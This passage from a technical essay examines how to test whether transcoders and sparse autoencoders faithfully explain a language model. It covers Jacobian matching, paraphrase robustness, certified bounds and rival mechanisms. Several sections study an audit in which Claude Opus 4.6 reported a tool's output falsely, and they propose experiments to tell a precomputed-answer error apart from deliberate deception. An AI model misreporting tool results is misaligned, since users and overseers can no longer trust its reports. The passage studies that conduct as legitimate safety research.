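Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks probably use very different strategies. The high agreement among the networks is harder to interpret because they were all trained on the same images, from ImageNet. Networks with different designs may share errors because they share training data, and training ties a transcoder even more closely to its target. The judge should therefore also calculate the score between the target and an unrelated model of similar accuracy. A replacement model's score of 0.75 would mean little if the unrelated model scored 0.70.

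According to Geirhos and colleagues, shared errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They are not sufficient because two different sorting algorithms that never make mistakes have identical error records. Whether they are necessary depends on where the errors come from. A replacement can follow the same steps as its target and still score lower because small reconstruction errors build up and spoil its answers on a random set of prompts. A low score therefore counts most against a replacement if its extra errors form a pattern, for example if they all involve rare inputs. If they look random, the replacement may just be imprecise.

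The score also ignores what the wrong answers were. If the target outputs 85 for 36 + 59 and the replacement outputs 97, Geirhos and colleagues' method counts this as agreement because both are wrong. Conrad's letter experiment shows that the specific errors can reveal how a task was done. For replacement models, the judge should therefore also record how often both give the same wrong answer, which is unlikely to happen by chance when many wrong answers are possible.

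The size of an error can also help. The graphs for addition suggest that one group of features finds the last digit while another estimates the sum. If only the estimate fails, the answer should be wrong by a multiple of ten, such as 85 or 105 instead of 95. If only the last digit fails, the answer should be wrong by a few units. A replacement that divides the work as the target does should make each kind of error on the same sums as the target.

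### Signatures for the Opus 4.6 audit

Researchers could also use signatures to test the finding about Claude Opus 4.6 without relying on the replacement model. If the false report came from the precomputed answer, as Anthropic concluded, such reports should become rarer as the problems get harder, because the model will less often have precomputed an answer. On problems it can't solve without the tool, it should usually report what the tool returned.

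The model's mistakes would allow a stricter test. Auditors could first ask the model to solve many problems without a tool and pick out those it consistently gets wrong in the same way. They could then give it a tool that returns the correct answers. If the precomputed answer determines the report, the model should sometimes say that the tool returned its own wrong answer. A match between these false reports and its earlier mistakes would be hard to explain unless the model had already computed the answer.

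This would support Anthropic's conclusion about where the number came from, but not its conclusion about intention. A model that meant to deceive its user would also need a number to replace the tool's, and its own answer would be an obvious choice. Changing the instructions, as Bannon did, could help a little. If the false reports disappeared when the prompt asked for an exact copy of the tool's output, they would depend on how the model interprets its task and wouldn't be a fixed effect of the precomputed answer. A complete replacement model should show the same change.

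## Testing nearby, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

A replacement model is trained only to match its target on the training data, and two mechanisms that agree on that data can differ everywhere else. If the data contain only the inputs 0 and 1, the rules $y=x$ and $y=x^2$ fit equally well, but at 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. The text used to train a transcoder covers far more cases but still leaves gaps, and the prompts that matter most for safety are often unusual.

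### Right beside a memorised point

The disagreement can begin very close to a training example. In Olah's absolute-value network, where a transcoder memorised a repeated data point, the target takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For $x_i=-0.4$, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4. Each output depends only on the corresponding input. Olah replaced a fraction of the training examples with one fixed point, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$. In the other examples, every input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1.

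Without repeats, the transcoder recovered the target's neurons almost exactly. When $p$ made up 5% of the examples, it also learned what Olah calls a datapoint feature, which adds

$$p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\,p\cdot x-b)$$

to the output. Here $p\cdot x$ is the sum of the first three inputs, and $w$ and $b$ are constants learned in training. The ordinary features for those three inputs shifted so that they stayed off at $p$. The amount of memorisation depended on the product of two things: how often the point recurred and how strongly training penalised active features.

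Take $w=1$ and $b=2$, so that the feature equals $3-2=1$ at $p$ and supplies all three outputs. Suppose also that the ordinary features stay off close to $p$. If someone lowers the third input, the first three outputs are:

| Third input | Target network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 1, 1, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |

The third output is right in every row, so a researcher who checked only that output would find no error. The first two outputs are wrong because they fall along with the third. A more selective feature does even worse. With $w=3$ and $b=8$, the feature still equals 1 at $p$ but only 0.1 when the third input is 0.7, so all three outputs drop close to zero.

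The Jacobian reveals the fault at $p$ itself. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ increases. For the first three inputs and outputs, with $w=1$,

$$J_{\mathrm{target}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both models output 1, 1, 1 at this point, so the reconstruction error is zero. But tracing the transcoder's first output back to its causes would lead to all three inputs, whereas the target computes its first output from the first input alone.

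Olah also argues for comparing Jacobians instead of weights, because some changes to a layer's weights leave its function, and therefore its Jacobian, the same. Examples are reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. However, the comparison covers only the small region around an input in which no neuron or feature switches on or off.

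### Training a transcoder to match the Jacobian

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, penalizes the difference between the two Jacobians. In this example the penalty would be 6, because the Jacobians differ by 1 in each of the six off-diagonal entries.

In Gemma 3 4B, whose MLPs read and write 2,560 numbers, each table has about 6.6 million entries, and every token has its own table. Olah's cheaper estimate multiplies the difference by a random vector $v$. If the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length of the result has the right average:

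$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert (J_{\mathrm{MLP}}-J_{\mathrm{TC}})\,v\rVert^2=\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}-J_{\mathrm{TC}}\rVert_F^2$$

Suppose each entry of $v$ is randomly 1 or −1. In the example, $v=(1,1,1)$ gives 12 and $v=(1,1,-1)$ gives 4. Of the eight possible vectors, two give 12 and six give 4, so the average is 6. Standard training software can compute each product without building either table.

The penalty removed the datapoint feature from Olah's toy network, but a transcoder can also get around it with features that barely activate. Suppose a transcoder lacks a slope of 1 that the target has at $x=1$. Adding the feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ would supply that slope, with an activation of 1. The feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.99)$ has the same slope at that point but an activation of only 0.01, so a penalty on total activation is a hundredth as large. This feature is already off at $x=0.98$. Researchers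 who study adversarial attacks call a similar trick gradient masking. Olah found that a sparsity penalty closer to a plain count of active features helped significantly. Testing larger input changes can also help detect the trick, because a slope that exists only at the training points will not predict their effects.

Superposition makes it hard to tell whether a remaining mismatch is harmless interference or part of a false mechanism. If a network spreads one concept over ten shared neurons, Olah expects its Jacobian to contain one strong response for that concept and nine weak ones for others. A readable transcoder should leave out the weak responses. Olah presents all of this as preliminary and with low confidence.

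### Jacobians in real language models

Later studies tested finished transcoders by writing the entries of each Jacobian as one long list and calculating the cosine similarity between the two lists. By this measure, the faulty transcoder in the example scores $3/(\sqrt3\times3)=0.58$ at $p$.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues used the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing* to compare transcoders with another kind of replacement, mixtures of many small linear transformations, only a few of which switch on for any token. The mixtures had substantially higher Jacobian similarity than transcoders with the same number of active units. Making transcoders larger seemed to lower their Jacobian similarity.

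Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference by a limit on how many kinds of change a transcoder can respond to. Each active feature detects one direction and writes one direction, so a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions. A linear transformation can respond to changes in many directions at once, but it is less readable. Lindsey and colleagues could often say when a transformation switched on, but they found it harder to say what it did, and many of the connections in their graphs ran through transformations that select for words such as "is".

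Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 for a transcoder in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B. This is far above chance, because two unrelated tables with millions of entries would score close to 0, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the highest possible score. The transcoder had about 47 active features per token. If the layer responded equally strongly in all 2,560 directions, no transcoder of that kind could score above $\sqrt{47/2560}\approx0.14$. Because 0.3 is higher, the real layer must respond more strongly in some directions than in others, but we would need to know how much more to say how close 0.3 is to the maximum.

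Sparsity seems to account for part of the shortfall. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested a pruned MLP, which keeps only the layer's most active neurons. Those neurons are part of the true mechanism, yet in late layers the pruned MLP's Jacobian similarity was only equal to the transcoder's or somewhat higher. A low Jacobian similarity therefore doesn't prove that a replacement model's mechanism is false.

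The evidence against particular features is stronger. The features that match single neurons reached 0.3 on their own. The remaining features together reached only about 0.05, although they account for roughly a third of the feature activity in that layer. If an explanation relies mainly on these remaining features, a judge has little reason to expect the layer to respond to small changes as the explanation predicts. In two open cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most heavily to later layers also tended to match neurons least. This fits the concern about shortcuts across layers, but Shabalin and Piotrowski call the finding preliminary, and they didn't test larger interventions. Neither study trained a transcoder to match the Jacobian, so it is still unclear whether Olah's remedy works in a full-size model.

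### Unfamiliar text

Researchers found similar failures before transcoders were in use. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer transformer to complete sequences of nested brackets. After "( [ ] { }", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network's second layer predicted the closing bracket by attending to the most recent bracket still open.

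A transformer computes where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors by keeping only the few directions in which the vectors varied most on training sequences. With four directions, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

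The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was usually enough for familiar sequences. A direction that varies little in the training data can still be essential on harder inputs, but a method that keeps only the directions that vary most will discard it.

Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. In another version, Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the token with the highest attention score. This version matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate than the original on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, so a safety researcher who relied on it would have underestimated how often the original fails on those sequences.

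The same kind of gap appeared in a four-layer model trained on Java code. Simplified attention matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, particularly for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component that copies such names reduced agreement with the original on those names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference, perhaps because surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. These networks were small and the simplifications were cruder than a transcoder, so the figures don't carry over to larger networks or transcoders. But the results show that a good match on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee a good match on new ones, even when the original handles the new ones well.

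In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders for GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B on three kinds of unfamiliar text: web pages from after the models' training, financial filings and prompts designed to provoke false statements. Such text changes the main directions in which a network's activations vary, but the directions of the replacement's features stay fixed. If the main direction was (1, 0) in training and becomes (0.8, 0.6), a replacement that can produce outputs only along (1, 0) misses $0.6^2=36\%$ of the squared length of an activation in the new direction.

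Their remedy keeps every feature's activation but rotates and refits the directions the features write, using about 2,000 activation vectors from the new text. On the prompts that provoke false statements, this lowered the loss added by GPT-2's transcoder from 0.047 to 0.001. It also changed the explanation for a prompt that GPT-2 completes with "American". The three selected features originally favoured unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55, so someone reading the original transcoder would have concluded that they worked against the answer. After the adjustment, the same features with the same activations favoured nationalities by 1.39.

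The geometric mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Rotating the directions without refitting them removed the measured mismatch entirely, but it made the transcoder worse at identifying features whose removal affected the output. Its score on that test fell from 0.74 to 0.44, while the full method raised it to 0.96. Lim and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping the activations doesn't guarantee that the features keep their meanings, so researchers who adjust a transcoder for new text should check its labels again, particularly labels based on what a feature adds to the transcoder's output.

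### Paraphrases and worst cases

An adversary can look for inputs on which the explanation fails. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that tiny changes to a text can alter a sparse autoencoder's features without notably affecting the target network's activations.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders for models from five families, using sentences from Wikipedia and three strengths of paraphrase. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym from a dictionary database. A medium one replaces every content word before the word under study, and for a major one a language model rewrites the sentence. They measured how many of the 20 most active features survived, using the Jaccard index:

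$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the top 20 features before and after the change. If the two lists share 10 features, the union has 30 and the index is 0.33. The averages over all layers were:

| Model and replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
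| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.79 means about 18 of the 20 features remained, and 0.13 means four or five did. In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, only about two remained after major paraphrases.

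These figures exaggerate the effect of an ordinary rewording. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for paraphrases of a sentence and drew a box around them, spanning the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate. They then searched the box for the point that changed the features most. If two paraphrases have activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which may not correspond to any sentence.

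Their main illustration has the same limitation. In a request about how to "culture a sample", four of the eight most active features concerned biology, and after the attack none did. The altered features come from a point in the box that they found by suppressing those four features, not from the request with "someone" changed to "somebody", although they present the change as the effect of that synonym. The result shows that an attacker who could choose activations freely within the box could hide the biological features, but not that the synonym alone would hide them.

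### An unfaithful replacement or a changed target

Even with real sentences, a low overlap wouldn't show that the replacement is at fault. GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases, so its computation must have changed in those cases, and a faithful replacement should reflect that. Ladner and Althoff also chose words with many dictionary senses, so a synonym elsewhere in the sentence could change which sense the model used.

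A high overlap isn't proof of faithfulness either. As Ladner and Althoff point out, a replacement with the same features active on every input would always score 1. The judge therefore has to know what happened in the target:

| | Features stay the same | Features change |
|---|---|---|
| Target's activations stay almost the same | Expected of a faithful replacement | The replacement is unstable |
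| Target's activations change | The replacement may be missing the change | Unclear until someone compares the two changes |

The finding by Li and colleagues belongs in the upper-right cell. Many of the paraphrase results could belong in the lower-right cell. The predicted next token is only a rough guide to which row applies, because a tiny change can flip a close prediction and a large internal change can leave the prediction unchanged.

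Investigators could apply the same comparison to the Opus 4.6 audit by rewording the mathematical problem and drawing a new attribution graph for each wording. Suppose the model kept reporting 491, but the graphs showed the path from its precomputed answer for only some wordings. If the model's own activations hardly differed between wordings, the graphs would be unreliable. If they differed a lot, Opus 4.6 might reach the false report in more than one way, and the original graph would describe only one of them.

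### Certified bounds on the difference

A more direct approach is to give the target layer and its replacement the same activations and compare their outputs. This separates the replacement's errors from changes in the target. Ladner and Althoff call a transcoder $\delta$-equivalent to an MLP on a set of activations $\mathcal{H}$ if

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h)-\mathrm{TC}(h)\rVert_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every } h\in\mathcal{H}$$

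The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in any single output coordinate. For a sparse autoencoder, the error is the difference between its output and its input. In the absolute-value example with $w=1$, the transcoder has no error at $p$, so $\delta$ can be 0 if the set contains only $p$. If the third input can be anything from 0.7 to 1, the first output can be wrong by up to 0.3, so the smallest valid $\delta$ is 0.3.

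For a real layer, nobody can check every point in the box or easily calculate the exact value, but it can be bounded from both sides:

- An attack gives a lower bound. If it finds a point where the outputs differ by 0.2, the true worst case is at least 0.2.
- A verifier gives an upper bound. It passes the whole box through both networks, rounding outwards whenever it can't describe the resulting set exactly. If every possible difference stays below 0.5, this proves that the worst case is at most 0.5.

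The upper bound can be much too high. In the example, both models' third outputs range from 0.7 to 1. A verifier that used only these ranges would give an upper bound of 0.3 on their difference, although the two outputs are always equal. Ladner and Althoff reduce this problem by tracking how both outputs depend on the same input.

For GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff certified a typical upper bound below 1 for the autoencoder in layer 1, which is about as large as the differences that paraphrases cause in that layer's residual stream. The upper bounds grew in later layers, and were generally larger for transcoders than for autoencoders. The lower bounds also rose with depth, so the trend isn't just an artefact of the verifier. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the replacements are less faithful in later layers. But $\delta$ is an absolute error, and the residual stream tends to grow from layer to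 layer, so some of the increase may only reflect larger activations.

They then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to reduce the possible error over a whole box and not only at individual points. This verification-aware training lowered the certified bound by about 90% on the paraphrase boxes. In a separate test, they let each coordinate move by a fixed distance. The median certified bounds were:

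| Distance allowed | Standard training | Verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,100 |

The retrained autoencoder had the worse guarantee very close to the original input. The method trades some accuracy on ordinary inputs for better behaviour farther away.

The retrained autoencoder's guarantee is also weak in absolute terms. Its median bound on the paraphrase boxes was about 50, while the boxes typically extended about 0.7 from their center in their widest direction. If the error changes along a straight line between −0.7 and 0.7 and never exceeds 50, its slope can be as large as $50/0.7\approx70$. An autoencoder should reproduce its input, so the correct slope for its output is 1. The bound therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the autoencoder responds correctly to a small change, though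 the true error may be far below what the verifier could prove.

Retraining cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14. Ladner and Althoff count this as a gain in interpretability, but fewer features may also leave out concepts that the model uses. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 under every change within the box if fewer than 20 other features could exceed its lowest activation. Ladner and Althoff could prove this for only two or three of the top 20 features. They attribute the low number to GPT-2's own sensitivity to paraphrase, because the retrained autoencoder follows GPT-2 more closely. That is plausible, but the other 17 or 18 features might also stay in the top 20 without the verifier being able to prove it.

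### From one layer to the whole model

A certified bound for one layer applies only while the activations stay inside that layer's box. Ladner and Althoff built each box from the paraphrases they had tried, so another paraphrase could fall outside it. To prove something about all the inputs in a set, they would have to show that every possible output of the first block fits into the second block's box, and so on to the end of the network. In layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for this. Enlarging them would make the bounds much looser. In the table, going from 0.1 to 0.5 raised even the retrained autoencoder's bound from 95 to about 18,000.

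A complete replacement model would need even larger boxes, because each layer would read activations that earlier replacements had already distorted. A bound for the MLPs would also leave out attention. The method doesn't yet cover cross-layer transcoders, so it can't rule out the shortcut in which an early feature supplies a later layer's result.

Ladner and Althoff add that a faithful replacement can still be incomplete. If it has too few features, it may have none for the unsafe behaviour an auditor is looking for. They suggest that an error that stays large despite retraining could indicate missing features. A small error would not rule them out, because $\delta$ limits the size of what the replacement misses in each coordinate, not its importance. A signal small enough to fall below the bound could still determine what the network does in a later layer.

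## Ruling out rival mechanisms and checking that the tests can fail

When a replacement model passes a test, the pass supports its mechanism only if rival mechanisms would probably have failed. For two candidate mechanisms, $M_1$ and $M_2$, a pass changes the odds between them as follows:

$$\frac{P(M_1\mid\text{pass})}{P(M_2\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid M_1)}{P(\text{pass}\mid M_2)}$$

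Suppose a judge initially considers two rival mechanisms, $M_1$ and $M_2$, equally likely, and $M_1$ has a 95% chance of passing a test. If $M_2$ has a 90% chance, a pass raises the odds in favour of $M_1$ from 1:1 to only about 1.06:1. If $M_2$ has a 5% chance, the odds rise to 19:1. The judge therefore has to work out what the rivals predict. Psychologists found this surprisingly hard when they tried to determine whether people search their memory one item at a time.

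### Parallel searches that look serial

In Sternberg's memory experiment, reaction times rose almost linearly with the length of the list. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains that such a result rules out only some parallel searches, though many psychologists came to treat it as proof of a serial search. If all the comparisons run at once and don't slow each other down, a longer list still takes longer, because the search has to wait for the slowest comparison. But each extra item adds less time than the one before, so the times follow a curve.

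A parallel search with limited capacity can produce the straight line. Suppose each comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average at full capacity, and the search divides its capacity equally among the unfinished comparisons. Six digits then need six comparisons' worth of work, whether the search does them in turn or together. The table gives the average time in milliseconds until the last comparison finishes, if single comparison times follow an exponential distribution:

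| Digits in the list | Serial | Parallel, unlimited capacity | Parallel, shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 57 | 76 |
| 4 | 152 | 79 | 152 |
| 6 | 228 | 93 | 228 |

A rising line is therefore mainly evidence of limited capacity. A flat line can be much stronger evidence against an ordinary serial search, which can't compare more items without taking longer. Townsend complains that psychologists paid too little attention to this asymmetry. He also doubts that the serial reading is always the simpler one, as some of its defenders argued. Practice can make search time almost independent of the number of items, and it seems simpler to suppose that a parallel search gained capacity than that a serial search became parallel.

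Townsend's main reply to the mimicry is to measure something else. Researchers can slow two processes separately and then together, as in Sternberg's additive-factors method, but with predictions for parallel processes too. Suppose each process takes 100 milliseconds, and each manipulation adds 50 to one of them:

| | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 | 250 | 300 |
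| Parallel, waits for both | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Parallel, stops at the first to finish | 100 | 100 | 150 |

In the serial case, the joint delay equals the sum of the separate delays. In the parallel case, it is smaller than the sum if the response has to wait for both processes, and larger if the response needs only the first to finish. Townsend and others proved that these patterns also hold when processing times are random, provided that the parallel processes are independent and each manipulation affects only one process.

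Even this test can't distinguish the shared-capacity search from the serial one. The shared-capacity search's processes compete for capacity, so they aren't independent, and 50 milliseconds of extra work on either one delays the finish by the same amount. Its row in the table would be 200, 250, 300, just like the serial one. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, therefore advise researchers to consider together whether the system is serial or parallel, when it stops, whether its processes depend on each other, and how much capacity it has. Several measurements together will fit fewer combinations of these properties than a single measurement would.

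### Representations that behaviour can't separate

Psychologists had a similar dispute about whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as abstract propositions (statements that can be true or false). Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle this, because behaviour depends on both the representation and the processes that use it. In Kosslyn's experiment, people took longer to shift their attention between distant places on an imagined map. A theory in which people scan across a picture predicts this, but so does one in which they store a list of coordinates and update them in small steps.

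The general recipe for such mimicry is short. Suppose a reversible function $f$ translates every state of the first theory into a state of the second. For any process $P$ in the first theory, the second can then use

$$P'=f\circ P\circ f^{-1}$$

which translates a state back, applies $P$ and translates the result forward again. Anderson had himself defended propositions, but he built a deliberately crude picture theory to show that its critics couldn't refute it. It stored a chess position as a few overlapping arrays of coloured dots, linked to strings of words such as "Knight attacks king". He thought that simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice somewhat, but that only decisive physiological data could show whether a representation is a picture or a set of propositions.

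Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's conclusions didn't follow from his theorem. One of the fallacies he listed was the assumption that a reversible function connects the states of rival theories. This objection has force because many different pictures fit the statement that a knight attacks a king, so nobody can recover the picture from the statement alone. The translations in $P'$ would also take time or effort, which might show up in an experiment. Anderson's argument still holds against anyone who tests a representation without saying which processes use it and how long they take.

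Researchers can read and change every activation in a neural network, which gives them the counterpart of Anderson's physiological data. Even so, they may not be able to single out one explanation.

### Many explanations of one small network

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is small enough to try out every possible explanation of certain kinds. They used two common strategies:

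- They looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all.
- They started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under every interchange intervention. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different mappings between them.

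The earlier two-neuron layer for the same function shows where such ambiguity comes from. Its first neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$, outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. The neuron computes OR if a judge counts everything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Only the OR reading works in that network, because under the AND reading neither neuron distinguishes (0, 0) from (0, 1), which need different outputs. But if a larger network had a spare neuron that distinguished them, both readings would pass.

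The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median network had 38 circuit interpretations, and with five it had 910,000. The median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the sparsest explanation didn't narrow them down to one either.

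These counts exaggerate the problem for someone judging a replacement model. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. If a network contains two redundant parts that can each compute XOR, each part counts as a perfect circuit, but the correct explanation includes both. A more worrying result is that two different algorithms passed every interchange intervention, which is among the strictest tests available.

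Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. Language models use the same neurons for far more than four tasks, so they might have fewer rival explanations. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so size and realistic data don't remove the ambiguity by themselves.

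### Mappings that fit anything

Causal abstraction requires a mapping between a network's activations and the variables of an explanation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any mapping, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task. Their mappings use a reversible function $\phi$. A researcher applies $\phi$ to a layer's activations, performs an interchange intervention on the result, and converts it back into activations with $\phi^{-1}$.

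The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input, and each possible output must be reachable from some setting of the layer's activations. The network must have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and it must solve the task. Under these conditions, $\phi$ can recover the whole input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. Then $\phi^{-1}$ can return activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, so the mapping's own computation produces the perfect match.

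Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, even in networks that can't do the task. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a flexible $\phi$, untrained language models of every size they tested matched the algorithm in 100% of interventions. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer $\phi$ gave a nearly perfect score at every step.

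The theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn such a mapping from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues measured these scores on inputs they had kept out of training, so testing on new inputs wasn't enough to expose the problem.

Restricting $\phi$ to linear functions makes it possible for the test to fail. In the same model, the linear mapping's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But the restriction assumes that the network stores information linearly. If a layer encodes one variable in a vector's length and another in its direction, no rotation can separate the two, so a linear test would reject a true explanation. A flexible mapping may also change where an explanation seems to hold. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear mappings scored much lower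 at the third layer than at earlier ones, while a non-linear mapping scored nearly perfectly at all of them.

Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the mapping should be. A practical compromise is to report the scores for both the trained network and an untrained copy at several levels of flexibility. The gap between the two scores is better evidence than the trained network's score alone.

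Natural language autoencoders are much more prone to this problem than transcoders, whose features each detect a single direction and then apply a threshold. The verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder is a full language model, so it could draw its own conclusion from the information in an activation and report it as something the target network had already worked out.

### When more of the same data doesn't help

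McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that testing more prompts often can't resolve such ambiguities. The paper is about scientists who use machine learning to find mechanisms in observational data, and one of its examples is the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells did predict outbreaks, and cleaning up often improved health, so observing more outbreaks of the same kind would have kept confirming the theory. Germ theory became convincing only when new evidence separated exposure to microbes from exposure to bad smells.

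McCormick also proves that some ambiguities remain even with unlimited data. If scientists relabel the hidden causes and adjust the measurement process to match, the observations stay the same, with or without noise. Explicit limits on the possible mechanisms and on how they produce the measurements can help when combined with data from conditions in which the rivals' predictions differ.

The situation is better for neural networks because researchers can create those conditions themselves. No ordinary input could have shown that the lookup table was a false explanation of the two-step XOR network, but setting $e$ to zero did.

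McCormick's definition of identification is also useful here. A question is identified if every mechanism that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer to it. A judge therefore doesn't have to find the one true mechanism of Claude Opus 4.6, only to rule out those that give a different answer about deception. Here are three candidates for why the model reported 491 when the tool had returned 492:

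| | Ordinary run | Inhibit deception-related activity before the answer | Activate it on a problem where the model normally reports the tool's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The precomputed answer alone decides, and deception-related activity only registers the false report | 491 | 491 | Still the tool's result |
| Deception-related activity selects the precomputed answer | 491 | 492 | The model's own answer |
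| Either one is enough | 491 | 491 | The model's own answer |

More runs of the first kind would never distinguish the three mechanisms, and the second test alone would rule out only one. The third test distinguishes the remaining two, but the edit has to be small enough not to disrupt the model in general.

### Comparing several replacement models

Different replacement models can serve as rival explanations of the same network. Researchers can train several with the same design but different random seeds to see which parts of an explanation depend on chance. They can then vary the design, for example by using separate transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and transcoders whose features stay close to single neurons. Since most transcoder features don't recur from one training run to the next, the comparison should focus on whether each replacement contains the intermediate step in question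 and predicts the same effects of interventions.

Agreement between replacements trained with different seeds is weak evidence if they all share a bias. A false step with an independent 30% chance of appearing in each of five replacements will appear in all five only 0.2% of the time. But a false step caused by the sparsity penalty, as in the XOR lookup table, may appear in all five almost every time. Using replacements with different designs makes a shared error less likely, though nearly all current designs reward sparsity in some way.

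Disagreement between replacement models is often more useful than agreement, because it suggests an experiment. When separate and cross-layer transcoders produced different accounts of how Gemma-2-2B completes the MIT licence, Lange and colleagues changed the features that only one of them contained and observed the effect on the target network. A judge can do this systematically by looking for the intervention for which two replacements' predictions differ most, then trying it on the target.

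### Testing for a shared interpretation

Comparing explanations is slow because someone has to work out each one first. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without knowing what it is. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

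The algorithm, called Congruity, first makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. These variants should all have the same interpretation. It then measures how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into another's, in both directions. Let $p_1$ be how often a variant of the first network is at least as close to another variant of itself as to a variant of the second network, and let $p_2$ be the same for the second network. The score is

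$$1-\lvert p_1+p_2-1\rvert$$

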